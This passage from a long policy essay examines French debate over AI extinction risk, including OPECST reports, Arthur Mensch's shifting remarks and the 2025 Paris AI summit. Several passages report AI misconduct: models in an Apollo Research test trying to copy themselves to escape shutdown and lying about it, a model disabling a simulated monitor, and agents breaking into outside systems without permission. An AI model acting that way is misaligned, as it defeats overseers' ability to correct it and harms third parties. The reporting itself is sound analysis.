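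Some of his other answers count against the idea that his opinions simply follow his investments. He regretted that the European Union was delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses, including those involving children, although he said the rules were bad for his new company, which sells educational AI products directly to parents. He also said that the rules for powerful models were no problem for a well-funded company like Mistral AI and mainly hurt smaller ones. When Chatelain asked which rules applied to companies with fewer than ten employees, he replied that he did not know the whole subject.

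He objected most to a threshold based on the computing power used to train a model, because it applies whether the model will forecast the weather or talk to children. He told the deputies that a developer whose model exceeds the threshold needs an authorization, but the Act instead requires the developer to notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report incidents. He also expected very powerful models to become easier to train, which would bring more small companies under the rules. He may well be right, but people who worry about loss of control would see the same forecast as a reason to want the rules.

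The four had interests, but that does not make them wrong about extinction. Pause IA has an interest too, since its campaign for a halt depends on people being alarmed. The better complaint about the commission's membership is that it included nobody to argue that the risk was serious. The government could have invited Sifakis, who had signed the extinction statement, without removing anyone from industry.

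### The letter to Biden and the Senate hearing

The counter-report also accuses members of the commission of misleading governments. One example is an open letter that investors, company founders and researchers sent to President Biden in November 2023, after his executive order on AI. The signatories feared the order would burden developers who publish their models openly. The campaigners object to LeCun's and Mensch's support for the letter because it claimed that recent advances had solved the "black box" problem, people's inability to follow how a model arrives at its answers.

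That claim was false. Researchers could then trace small parts of a model's computation, but they could not explain the behavior of a large model. The claim is also hard to reconcile with LeCun's remark to an interviewer five months earlier that current language models were "intrinsically unsafe". But people who sign a joint letter do not necessarily agree with every sentence, as the organizers of the pause letter had conceded about their own signatories. The letter is good evidence that the signatories were careless about an important technical claim, but weaker evidence that any one of them lied.

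The other example is Mensch's testimony to the French Senate, where, according to the counter-report, he assured senators that people who write this kind of software always control what it does. The campaigners date the hearing to 14 June 2024, but the Senate announced it as a 22 May hearing of its economic affairs committee. Mensch answered questions for 90 minutes, and French Tech Journal's *Spotlight Interview* lists French competitiveness, fundraising and recruitment among the main subjects, so the remark on control was a small part of the session.

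Mensch was right about the products of 2024 if he meant that a company can filter its model's answers or switch off its service. But developers discover much of a model's behavior only after training, so he was wrong if he meant that they decide in advance what it will produce. A senator without technical training could easily have taken the remark the second way, so the campaigners were justified in correcting it. Still, a loose answer in a long hearing does not show that he meant to deceive.

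### Critics who want different things

Pause IA is the French branch of PauseAI, a movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023. It wants an international agreement to stop the training of more powerful general-purpose models until people know how to control them and have democratically agreed to their development. This would be the most direct way to avoid losing control of such models, but also the hardest to carry out, because governments would have to monitor large computing centers and trust one another to do so. A halt in France alone would have little effect because the leading developers are elsewhere. The French government did not adopt the proposal, and at the Paris summit Macron promised that France would "accelerate".

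CeSIA began work in 2024 and has focused on technical research, teaching and advising policymakers. Its researchers have studied how well automatic safeguards detect dangerous requests to language models. In September 2025 it helped launch an international appeal for red lines, meaning uses and abilities of AI that all governments would agree to prohibit. Companies could keep developing AI within those limits.

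In its 2026 newsletter, the safety organization CeSIA argued for international red lines, mandatory independent audits, stronger legal liability for AI providers and mandatory incident reporting, after a poll it had commissioned found support for all four. It criticized the government for backing the European Digital Omnibus package, which would delay the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by almost two years. CeSIA agreed with Cédric O on this point, but he opposed the rules that matter most to people worried about loss of control, those for powerful models.

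CeSIA influenced diplomatic language more than French law. France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026, made working towards an international consensus on AI safety one of its digital priorities. CeSIA spoke at a United Nations consultation with more than 1,000 participants. In November, France sponsored the Paris Call, which lists loss of control as a risk. These steps are close to what CeSIA had asked for, though events such as the announcement of Mythos probably did more to bring them about than any French organization did.

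The UGICT-CGT represents engineers, managers and technicians within the CGT, one of France's largest union confederations. Its main concerns about AI are who decides to introduce a system, who keeps the money it saves and who answers for its mistakes. It wants employees to have a real say before their employer installs one. The commission was closer to the union on this than to the other critics, because it had recommended that employers and staff negotiate over the use of AI. French law already requires larger employers to consult elected staff representatives about new technology. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre enforced that duty by ordering a company to suspend AI tools it had begun to introduce before the consultation was over.

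The union's demands would do little about a model that became dangerous in a laboratory, where the staff may be as eager as the management to continue. A halt to training larger models would not help an employee whose manager uses existing software to monitor or replace people. An organization can reasonably support the counter-report for its pages on employment without having an opinion on extinction.

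The mathematician Lê Nguyên Hoang and his co-author El Mahdi El Mhamdi worry first about recommendation algorithms. Hoang helped found Tournesol, a non-profit project that asks volunteers to compare videos and recommends those they judge most worth watching. Their criticism does not depend on forecasts about superhuman machines, and it counters the common complaint that talk of AI risk distracts from present harm. When O repeated Luc Julia's comparison of AI with a hammer at the 2026 hearing, Chatelain made a similar argument, replying that a hammer does not decide where to strike, whereas a platform's algorithms choose what its users see.

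The EU's Digital Services Act, which O negotiated as a minister and still calls an excellent law, already required the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their recommendation systems create. Hoang goes further, demanding proof of safety before release. By 2026, enforcement was the weak point of even the existing law, and CeSIA complained that the European Commission punished platforms slowly and lightly.

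## The claim that existential risk is a Silicon Valley import

The counter-report accused members of the AI Commission of having interests that could bias their advice. French skeptics make a similar accusation against people who warn of human extinction, saying that such talk came from California, where it serves companies that sell AI or people with unusual beliefs about humanity's future.

The accusation has a commercial, an ideological and a political version. In the commercial version, AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem more powerful, or to win rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The ideological version traces the fear to transhumanism, a movement that wants technology to lift people above their natural limits, and to longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. The political version holds that talk of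 extinction, whoever started it, draws attention away from present harms and from France's dependence on American firms. Speakers often switch between these versions, although evidence against one can support another. For example, a company head who sincerely fears extinction contradicts the commercial version but fits the ideological one.

### Parliament's science office and the transhumanists

Parliament's science office, OPECST, set out most of the ideological version of the claim two months before Macron became president. *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée*, a report by a deputy and a senator (de Ganay and Gillot, 2017), described theories of the singularity as a dystopian prophecy that nobody could prove scientifically. The office adopted the report unanimously (OPECST, 2017).

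The two rapporteurs likened transhumanism to a religion and called Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who worked for Google, its main prophet. They also called him the chief propagator of the idea of existential risk, which is odd because Kurzweil looks forward to the singularity. By their own account, he expects people to become immortal in 2042 and the singularity to follow in 2045. The roboticist Raja Chatila told them that such talk was an ideology, which its proponents wanted to impose to erase the differences between humans and everything else. The rapporteurs' own objection was more political. They wrote of "écrans de fumée" (smokescreens) that keep people from asking the relevant questions.

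Their report is less dismissive than these phrases suggest. They called the short-term threat from a superintelligence a pure fantasy, but they also wrote that denying the possibility of human-level AI made no sense, and they accepted that the singularity could be a risk in the long term. They recommended emergency stop buttons for AI systems and warned that an abrupt stop could do serious damage. Chatila added that by the time anyone needs the button it is too late, so operators should constantly watch a system for early signs of deviation. Researchers who worry about loss of control would share these concerns about stopping AI systems.

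De Ganay and Gillot also complained that no serious argument supported the open letter on AI that the Future of Life Institute had published in January 2015. That was unfair, since the letter came with a research agenda on verification, security and control. But one of its supporters, Stuart Russell, gave the French visitors some reason for suspicion. He told them that the campaign had made good use of Stephen Hawking and that the operation had been a success, a remark that OPECST repeated in its 2024 report, *ChatGPT, et après ?*. The remark shows that the organizers knew how to get publicity, but it is weak evidence that they were insincere, because people who believe their own warnings also want publicity.

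The 2024 report took the ideological version further, arguing that "techno-pessimists" offer a false choice between a moratorium on AI research and the transhumanist project of upgrading people to keep pace with machines. It said techno-pessimism is sometimes a "faux nez" (a disguise) for transhumanism. The report drew on Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, who had told the rapporteurs that the web giants engage in a "double discours" (double talk), warning that AI will overtake us and then selling the remedy, as Elon Musk does with the brain implants of his company Neuralink. The essayist Laurent Alexandre suggested a simpler commercial motive. He told the office that Musk's biography made it plain that the moratorium was meant to give Musk's own Grok models time to catch up.

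Both explanations fit Musk, who signed the pause letter and founded an AI company within months, but not Bengio, who also signed it and doesn't sell implants or chatbots. OPECST dealt with this by putting Bengio in a separate category of "moderate pessimists", and conceded that his position had a better scientific basis. He had described himself to the rapporteurs as "agnostic" about AGI. Separating out the movement's most credible member makes the rest look more suspect than the movement as a whole. Even the remaining group included Siméon Campos, of the French organization SaferAI, who told the rapporteurs that AI would probably be the cause of his own death, a statement that is hard to explain as a sales pitch.

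The office ranked AGI as possible but uncertain, the singularity as less likely, and an existential risk from it as less likely still. The ranking must be right if each step depends on the one before, but it doesn't show that the final probability is small enough to ignore. If, for example, AGI has a 50 percent chance, AGI leads to a singularity half the time, and a singularity ends in catastrophe one time in ten, the risk is 2.5 percent. The ranking also leaves out routes to extinction that don't require a singularity, such as an engineered pathogen.

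### Longtermism and the arithmetic of the far future

Longtermists hold that a person's life matters equally whenever it takes place. If humanity survives, most of the people who will ever live have not been born yet, so preventing extinction protects far more lives than those of the present population. In 2013, the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that the Earth's future could hold at least 10^16 human lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average. If only the eight billion people now alive are counted, the same reduction would save 80.

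The strongest point in the ideological critique is that if future lives count in full, a donor can justify spending almost any amount on almost any speculative danger, and helping a hungry child today will always rank lower. Critics reasonably distrust a method that derives an overwhelming duty from a tiny, invented probability.

Longtermism makes much less difference when the probability of extinction is larger. Reducing that probability by one percentage point would save an expected 80 million people alive today, which matters even to someone who gives no weight to future generations. Bengio and LeCun mainly disagree about whether the danger is real and how large it is, and they can argue about that without taking a view on people in the distant future. A minister who rejects longtermism still has to judge whether the risk is one in a hundred or one in a hundred million.

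The journalist Thibault Prévost combined the ideological and commercial versions in *Les Prophètes de l'IA* (2024), whose subtitle translates as "Why Silicon Valley is selling us the apocalypse". He argues that the heads of AI companies preach both catastrophe and salvation and draw money and authority from both. Americans had already developed much of this critique, so if an American origin discredited the warnings about existential risk, it would also discredit a good part of the French case against them. In an article of the same year, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who had worked at Google, and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, grouped transhumanism, longtermism and five related movements under the acronym TESCREAL and traced them back to eugenics. OPECST drew on the same circle of critics when it noted that some people regard language models as "stochastic parrots",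 a phrase from a 2021 paper that Gebru co-wrote.

### Arthur Mensch, from religion to negligence

Mensch has used each version of the accusation at different times, beginning with the ideological one. In an April 2024 interview with the *New York Times*, summarized by Fortune (2024), he described the American industry's fascination with machines that surpass people as "very religious" and said that as an atheist he did not believe in AGI. But an atheist can examine the evidence for AGI in a way that he can't for God. The remark also doesn't show what he thinks of systems that fall short of AGI and are still dangerous.

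Mensch told *Le Monde* and the radio station France Inter on 20 February 2026 that extreme risks are "still science fiction". He was speaking at the AI summit in New Delhi, a year after the one in Paris, so the remark is not evidence of what he thought in 2023 or 2024. Anne Bouverot made her own remark about science fiction at the time of the Paris summit. The interviewers had asked Mensch to respond to two Americans, Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had proposed an international agency for AI like the one for atomic energy, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had written a long essay on advanced AI and biological weapons. In the English edition of the article, *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*, Mensch calls such statements "mostly distraction tactics".

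His reason was that the real danger in the near future was AI assistants influencing how people think and vote, and that the companies with the power to do this were the ones talking about extreme risks. This is the political version at its best, because he identifies a harm, who could cause it and why they might prefer to talk about something else. But it does not show that extreme risks are imaginary. The word "still" also limits his claim to the present, much as "today" limited the AI Commission's reassurance in 2024.

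At the same summit, he urged countries to own and control their AI systems, according to Business Today's *AI Will Change How The Economy Is Run* (2026). Mistral AI's business depends heavily on customers who want that control, so his alternative to the extinction story also describes the market for his products. That doesn't make it false, but anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because he sells AI has the same reason to discount this account.

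In June 2026, according to franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026), Mensch attacked the "marketing de la peur" (marketing of fear) of OpenAI and Anthropic, which were asking for regulation. He thought they simply wanted to stop competitors from catching up. A few weeks earlier he had responded to Pope Leo, a critic with no company to protect, who had called for international regulation to curb AI and had criticized its military use. RTÉ's *Mistral CEO rejects Pope Leo's AI criticism* quotes Mensch's view that "anguish" about AI was to be expected. He answered the pope on the substance, as he could also answer Amodei, by saying that Europe needed its own tools to deter rivals who use the technology.

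By September Mensch's complaint had changed again. *A cover for the negligence* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on the 29th he told CNBC the American debate about safety had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". He explained that agents with many tools can do things nobody expects and that companies need systems to contain them. This differs sharply from his reported assurance to the Senate in 2024 that developers always control their software. Accusing a rival of negligence implies that there is something to be careful about. Mensch could reply, as LeCun does, that a badly contained agent is an ordinary engineering failure and extinction is a different matter. But the September accusation fits poorly with the claim that his rivals invented the danger in order to sell it.

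### Dependence and distraction

Other French authors care less about motives than about who ends up in charge. In *La Silicolonisation du monde* (2016), the philosopher Éric Sadin described the spread of Silicon Valley's economic model as a new kind of colonization that its subjects and their governments ardently desire. In a 2018 book on AI, he warned that people were handing their judgement over to systems presented as sources of truth, which then direct their actions. Sadin blames the industry and its admirers, and shows little interest in scenarios where machines rebel. Yet if people permanently gave up their judgement, that would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived. Sadin, the most anti-Californian of these writers, thus fears something that Californian safety researchers also study.

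In May 2026, Cédric O argued to deputies that the rules for powerful models mainly hurt small companies. His argument is sometimes hard to distinguish from Mensch's, but it concerns whom the rules burden, and someone could accept it while believing that every warning is sincere.

OPECST illustrated the worry about dependence with a public ranking of language models, in which Mistral AI's best model ranked tenth in July 2024 and eighteenth four months later. The company also relied on partnerships with American firms, which the rapporteurs found sometimes opaque and a possible threat to sovereignty. They preferred the techno-optimists' focus on tangible difficulties because it suited pragmatic rules and realistic political action. The French foreign-policy institute Ifri (2024) argued more broadly that competing narratives about AI let those who tell them partly control political debate, while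 governments are torn between these narratives and their own technological ambitions. This argument applies equally to narratives of national decline and of extinction.

Americans make the distraction argument as well. In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (2025), Mark MacCarthy, who teaches at Georgetown University, called existential risks a distraction from "real and urgent risks". But his list of real risks includes unprecedented computer attacks and amateurs who make biological weapons, and he wants authorities to manage them by testing the models themselves. He therefore disagrees about what governments should do with Macron and O, who preferred to regulate uses.

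Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether talk of extinction crowds out other concerns. Their three experiments, published in 2025, involved more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States. Some participants read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people worry more about catastrophe, but not less about bias or misinformation. This is evidence against the political version of the claim as it applies to the public. It is weaker evidence about governments, since a reader can add a worry without giving anything up.

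### What did come from Silicon Valley

The claim that existential risk is an import is largely right about money and vocabulary. Bostrom defined "existential risk" in 2002, four years after he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, and the French "risque existentiel" is a literal translation. OPECST lists the institutions that spread the term and notes that Musk subsidized several of them, including Bostrom's institute at Oxford. Open Philanthropy, which has been the largest donor to AI safety, is funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It gave several million dollars to the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement. Jaan Tallinn, who made his money with Skype, helped found the Future of Life Institute.

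A small number of rich donors helped decide which dangers had full-time researchers and press officers. Hoang's work on recommendation algorithms had no comparable donor. Such funding can make an idea seem more widely held than it is, and French officials were right to ask who paid.

The claim oversimplifies the geography. Bostrom is Swedish and Tallinn Estonian, and the university institutes on OPECST's list were at Oxford and Cambridge. The office traced the idea that machines would overtake people to the English writer Samuel Butler, who published it in a newspaper in 1863. Its history of transhumanism fits the claim of a foreign import even less well. It credits Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit, as one of two men who introduced the concept in 1951, and it finds precursors in Condorcet and the engineer Jean Coutrot.

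An idea's origin can't settle whether it is true, but it matters more when people have only trust to rely on. A senator who believes in the danger only because Altman says so should consider Altman's commercial interests carefully. A researcher who has watched a model disable a simulated monitor has direct evidence of the model's behavior, which would have been the same whoever funded the laboratory.

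The commercial version also doesn't easily explain why others give the warning. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and Bengio has spent his career at a university. Both have reputations to protect, and Bengio raises money for safety research, but neither gains when OpenAI sells more subscriptions. In September 2024 a Chinese national standards committee also published a safety framework that lists, among future risks, AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself and tries to seize control from people. The committee's members presumably read English, so this is weak evidence that they reached the idea independently. But they had no reason to advertise American products, and even less reason to help American companies shut out Chinese ones.

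### How to tell a warning from a sales pitch

A warning is more credible when the speaker gave it in private, or before having anything to sell. Some evidence of this kind exists for OpenAI. In May 2015, before the company existed, Altman told Musk in an email that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought almost certainly not, and concluded that someone other than Google should do it first. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The commercial version of the claim leaves out that the fear looks real and was also a reason to join the race.

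A company's warnings about AI are also less likely to be only marketing if it loses money by withholding a product, publishes embarrassing facts about its own systems, or proposes rules that would bind it before anyone else. If marketing were the whole explanation, companies would describe vague, distant dangers and say little about their own failures.

Both sides could cite events from 2026. In July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models reached the internet during a test and got into the real systems of other organizations. On 12 September, Euronews' *Le PDG d'Anthropic Dario Amodei appelle les groupes d'IA à ralentir* (2026) reported Amodei's call for AI companies to slow down. Two days later, Linternaute's *Anthropic et Open AI* (2026) reported that the heads of OpenAI and of the company behind Grok also wanted a slowdown. An OpenAI agent had just entered an Australian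 government website without permission. Constantin recounts that on 28 September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet the company's safety standards.

The cancellation is better evidence of sincerity than the speeches, because it cost OpenAI sales, while a company that asks the whole industry to slow down gives up nothing until its rivals agree. The disclosures also gave cautious customers a reason to stay away. A cynic could reply that other customers may take news of a break-in as a sign of how capable the model is, and that a company facing lawsuits has selfish reasons to hold back a faulty product. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, told the companies to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic". By then the White House was also voicing the suspicion that French founders had directed at America.

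The industry was divided too. *Anthropic mise sur des évaluateurs indépendants en matière d'IA* describes a San Francisco conference at which Amodei repeated his appeal, while the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips, wanted development to go as fast as possible. Fear of AI evidently does not help every company in Silicon Valley sell its products.

Whether Mensch's charge that the leaders want to lock in their position holds depends on what they ask for. Mistral AI would stay behind for as long as a halt by every company lasted, but it would gain on the most advanced developers if only they slowed down. Mensch says that the American lead is "not extremely large" and that his company has no plans to slow down, so he should welcome a pause limited to those developers even if he thinks the reasons for it are nonsense.

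*Dario Amodei appelle de nouveau à ralentir le développement de l'IA* (Puel, 2026) presented Amodei's second essay on the subject to French readers on 3 December. Amodei opposes a general pause. He suggests that a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, which would slow the leading developers but not those behind them. He also wants mandatory risk assessments and outside testing for frontier laboratories. These requirements would burden Mistral AI more than Anthropic, so Mensch has a case on this point. A legislator who shared Mensch's suspicion could adopt the waiting period and have the state pay for the tests.

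## The Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025

In February 2025, France hosted the third summit in the series that Britain had begun at Bletchley Park. French officials who suspected that warnings of extreme risk mainly helped American companies now had a chance to turn the discussion to other topics. Macron chaired the summit with the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi. Nearly 100 countries, more than three times as many as had endorsed the Bletchley declaration, sent representatives to the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February. More than 1,000 people also came from companies, universities and civil society. The week around the summit included a scientific conference, a cultural weekend and a business day at Station F, a large start-up centre.

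### A new name and five tracks

The Seoul summit of May 2024 had already dropped "safety" from its name and added innovation and inclusion to its main themes, as Pouget (2024) notes in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy institute. France then chose "Action" for the Paris summit's name. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, the president of the European Commission, von der Leyen (2025), still told the leaders in Paris that they were attending the third summit on AI safety in just over a year.

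Bouverot took charge of the preparations in early 2024, as she was finishing the AI Commission's report. Five envoys worked under her, each with a group of governments, companies and associations that met from the summer onwards. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* describes the five tracks.

| Track | Envoy | What the organizers planned |
|---|---|---|
| Public interest AI | Martin Tisné | A foundation for open data, models and tools |
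| Future of work | Sana de Courcelles | A network of observatories to follow the effects on jobs |
| Innovation and culture | Roxanne Varza | Examples of useful AI, and respect for copyright |
| Trust in AI | Guillaume Poupard | Security tools, common standards and work on false information |
| Global governance | Henri Verdier | A shared framework to connect existing initiatives |

Safety had been the subject of the first summit, but in Paris it was part of the track on trust. Poupard, a former head of the state's cybersecurity agency, was a natural choice for a track about secure products. His group promised to deal with computer attacks, discrimination and serious risks from malicious use. The organizers called safety and security central to trust, and trust a condition for AI in the public interest, but people's trust in a product is a separate matter from whether anyone can still switch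 it off.

Critics complained that loss of control had disappeared from the program, and they were right. The organizers promised that "no subject will be avoided", but their description of the five tracks did not mention loss of control, which had had its own round table at Bletchley Park. In a foreword, Macron listed his concerns as the reliability of information, the protection of rights and access for everyone. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) gives three objectives: wide access to independent and safe AI, less harm to the environment, and effective and inclusive world governance.

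### What Bouverot said about science fiction

Critics often repeat that Bouverot dismissed existential risk as science fiction. *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, presents this remark as setting the tone. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, makes the same charge in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, and writes that delegates heard this dismissal from the opening address onwards.

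Her words in that address were less specific. According to China Daily's *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025), she said it was "high time that we move from science fiction to the real world" of AI's applications. She named no particular risk in that sentence. She had used the same contrast in the press kit to explain why the public should see AI at work. Five days before the opening, she told deputies that people who try AI discover a concrete tool with advantages and drawbacks. On these occasions "science fiction" could mean exaggerated hopes as easily as exaggerated fears.

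An interview published four days before the summit supports the critics better. Asked about the omission of AI escaping human control, Bouverot answered that there was "no evidence of that risk today". She said there had been "a bit of a science fiction moment" at the time of Bletchley Park. The critics therefore described her opinion fairly, though they attributed it to a speech in which she had not quite expressed it.

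Bouverot's answer was also too strong. Two months earlier Apollo Research, which tests AI models, had given several leading models a fictional scenario in which someone was about to shut them down. Some of them tried to copy themselves to another server, and sometimes lied when the researchers asked about it. The copying failed and the scenario was artificial, so nobody could conclude that these models could escape. But the experiment was evidence that a model might try, which is one condition for the risk to be real. She could have said that existing systems posed no immediate danger, and most experts would have agreed.

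### The safety report and the promises made in Seoul

The first *International AI Safety Report*, which governments at the Bletchley Park summit had commissioned from Bengio, came out on 29 January 2025, less than two weeks before the Paris summit. It was the closest thing yet to the "IPCC" for AI that France had proposed in 2018.

The Paris organizers left Bengio's report out of the main hall. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, the American forecaster Wildeford complains that France pushed the 298-page report into one of many side events, and both Transformer and Ó hÉigeartaigh place the discussion in a back room. All three disliked the summit, but the official documents support their accounts. The organizers' press kit does not name the report and refers only to a scientific consensus that work since Bletchley Park had begun to establish. The leaders who signed the final declaration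 acknowledged texts from UNESCO, the African Union, the OECD and others, but did not mention the report. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, published a more sympathetic account by someone who attended. Its *AI Action Summit report* describes Bengio's report as somewhat out of step with a summit that preferred "tools not rules".

At the Seoul summit, 16 companies, including Mistral AI, had promised to identify, assess and manage serious risks from their most advanced models, and to publish their methods in time for the Paris summit. The Paris organizers wrote beforehand that the summit would review these voluntary commitments.

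Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet of SaferAI report in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* that the program included no follow-up with the companies. Ó hÉigeartaigh recalls that participants hastily arranged their own presentations of company safety plans in hotels around the city. In the declaration, the leaders praise the earlier summits for advancing cooperation on safety but only "note" the commitments, which in diplomatic language means they neither endorse them nor ask for more. Bouverot had said before the summit that companies already had plenty of commitments and that she wanted to make them compatible with one another.

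Most of the large developers kept their promise even though France had dropped the review. Wildeford welcomed new safety frameworks from Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, but found none from Mistral AI and complained that nobody seemed to care. Dropping the review spared Mistral, France's best-known AI company, an awkward question on the day its promise fell due, though nothing shows that France did so to protect the company. A voluntary promise depends on somebody asking about it in public, and France, as host of the summit, was best placed to ask. Later in 2025 Mistral signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires developers of the most capable models to have a written safety framework.

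### The case for a different summit

Bouverot explained the French approach to the National Assembly's foreign affairs committee on 5 February. She appeared with Benoît Tabaka of Google France and Julien Nocetti, an adviser in the foreign ministry's planning staff who spoke in his own name. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025) records that she wanted to make AI more concrete by showing its uses in health, industry, climate policy and education. She also spoke openly of an economic aim, to put France and Europe on the world map of AI.

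Some of the French reasons concerned who takes part. The organizers counted seven countries that belonged to all the major international initiatives on AI and 119 that belonged to none. Maddyness' *Everything you need to know about the AI Action Summit* (2025) quotes the Élysée as wanting a global conversation that would not be "just a conversation between the US and China". Nocetti told the deputies that companies in rich countries profit from data labeled by people in poorer ones, and that diplomats had hardly discussed the resulting inequality. Pouget thought the French message would appeal to many governments because their greatest worry about AI was missing out on its benefits.

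That was a good reason to invite more countries and add subjects, but it does less to explain why France removed the subject of loss of control. Losing control of AI would threaten poorer countries too, and their governments have even less influence over developers than France does.

Other reasons concerned harm people could already see. Bouverot expected AI to transform many jobs, and wanted training and negotiation between employers and staff. The organizers warned that the AI sector's energy needs could be ten times higher in 2026 than in 2023, which they called unsustainable. Paris was the first of these summits to discuss energy, and France launched a coalition for sustainable AI there with two United Nations agencies. The subject suited France, which has surplus low-carbon electricity to sell to data centres.

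The industrial part of the argument was about open models, which anyone may download and adapt. Bouverot described a "troisième voie" (third way), different from the American and Chinese approaches, in which Europeans would build smaller open models for particular purposes. These would cost less to run and use less energy. She cited the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had just alarmed American investors with a cheap and capable model, as proof that newcomers could compete this way. Nocetti pointed out that DeepSeek had not published all its data, so its model was not fully open.

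An open model lets a French hospital run AI on its own computers without permission from a company in California. But the developer cannot take the model back or prevent others from removing its safeguards. Tabaka touched on this when he told the deputies that Google had decided against opening Gemini, its most powerful model, in order to control its use, and had released a separate open model, Gemma, developed in Paris. Neither Bouverot nor the deputies pursued the point, although it is the main objection that people worried about extreme risks have to her third way.

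Finally, French officials feared that rules made in the name of safety would protect the companies that were already ahead. Pouget found this fear in the AI Commission's 2024 report. An American order required companies that rent out computing power to tell the US government when foreigners used it to train powerful models. The commission saw the order as an attempt to slow foreign developers, spy on them and strengthen American dominance. Pouget observed that the commission seemed unimpressed that the US government had imposed reporting duties on American developers too. The French had reason to suspect an order that gave one government information on its rivals' work, but this suspicion is a poor objection to tests of every developer's models by an international body, an arrangement of the kind a summit could have discussed.

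At the hearing, twenty deputies from across the political spectrum asked about DeepSeek, jobs, electricity, racist algorithms and child abuse images, but none asked about loss of control. Jean-Paul Lecoq, who sat with the Communists, came closest when he recalled that ethics committees had restrained human cloning and asked whether such a committee could limit AI, especially in weapons. Tabaka replied that the national ethics committee was already working on such questions, then moved on to jobs. Only Nocetti referred to existential risk. He described a contest between techno-optimists and "alarmistes" (alarmists), which had hardened into an argument over innovation and regulation.

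### 109 billion euros

On the eve of the summit Macron announced on television that private investors would put 109 billion euros into AI in France over the coming years. Most of it was for data centres. *IA : avec l'annonce de « 109 milliards d'euros d'investissements » privés* (Piquard, *Le Monde*, 2025) lists the main promises.

| Investor | Amount, in billions of euros | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
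| United Arab Emirates, with French partners | 30 to 50 | A data-centre campus, meant to be Europe's largest |
| Brookfield, a Canadian fund | 20 by 2030 | A data centre at Cambrai and related equipment |
| Bpifrance, the public investment bank | 10 by 2029 | French AI companies and the spread of AI |
| Iliad, a French telecommunications group | 3 | Mainly data centres |
| Mistral AI | "Several" | Its own data centre south of Paris |

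These promises add up to between 63 and 83 billion euros, plus several billion from Mistral AI. The 20 billion euro gap comes from the range given for the Emirati campus. One of the investors is a public bank.

Macron called the total the French equivalent of Stargate, the 500-billion-dollar American project announced in January. He was right per inhabitant, since the French total comes to about 1,600 euros each and the American one to about 1,400. But Stargate was a single project on top of everything else American companies were building, and it was planned over four years, while the French promises had no common deadline. Wildeford also cautioned that nobody yet knew how investors would spend the French money or whether they would invest as much again.

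The largest investment, the Emirati campus, has moved slowly. In May 2025 its partners said they expected to begin construction in the second half of 2026 and open the site in 2028. On that schedule, it will open almost three years after Macron's announcement. Piquard had already identified the electricity grid, which was under strain around Paris and Marseille, as a possible problem, and thought that investment on this scale made the summit's message about frugal AI less clear.

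Macron returned to the subject of investment when he closed the first day. He told investors that they had to choose Europe and France for AI, and added, "this is exactly what this summit is about" (Macron, 2025, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*). He changed President Trump's phrase "drill, baby, drill" to "plug, baby, plug", and said France had 35 sites ready for data centres and had exported 90 terawatt-hours of electricity the year before.

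Macron promised to handle building permits and other authorizations the way France had handled the repair of Notre-Dame cathedral, with a fixed deadline, simpler procedures and one person in charge. He said Europe would simplify its rules and "synchronize with the rest of the world". He also promised to defend copyright and protect children, and put off questions of regulation until the next day's meeting of leaders. The published text of the speech does not contain the words "risk" or "safety".

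The public-interest foundation, Current AI, started with 400 million dollars, about a sixth of the 2.5 billion euros over five years that the committee's chair had spoken of at the hearing on 5 February. Its founders hoped to raise the rest. The founding governments were France, Germany, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Morocco, Chile, Finland and Slovenia. They wanted it to pay for things that companies neglect, such as data in languages with few speakers online and scientific databases that anyone can use. Bouverot's model for this was AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which its makers could train only because biologists had spent decades filling a public database.

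### Vance and Macron on rules

The American vice president, JD Vance, addressed the leaders on the morning of 11 February. He told them that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). He said that American AI would remain the world's standard and other countries' preferred choice, that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, that AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and that it would create jobs for American workers. He also said that AI would never replace human beings, but did not explain why.

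Vance attacked the European Union's rules on online content and personal data and said that America "cannot and will not accept" tighter foreign rules for its technology companies. His best-known remark from the same speech (*JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*) was that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

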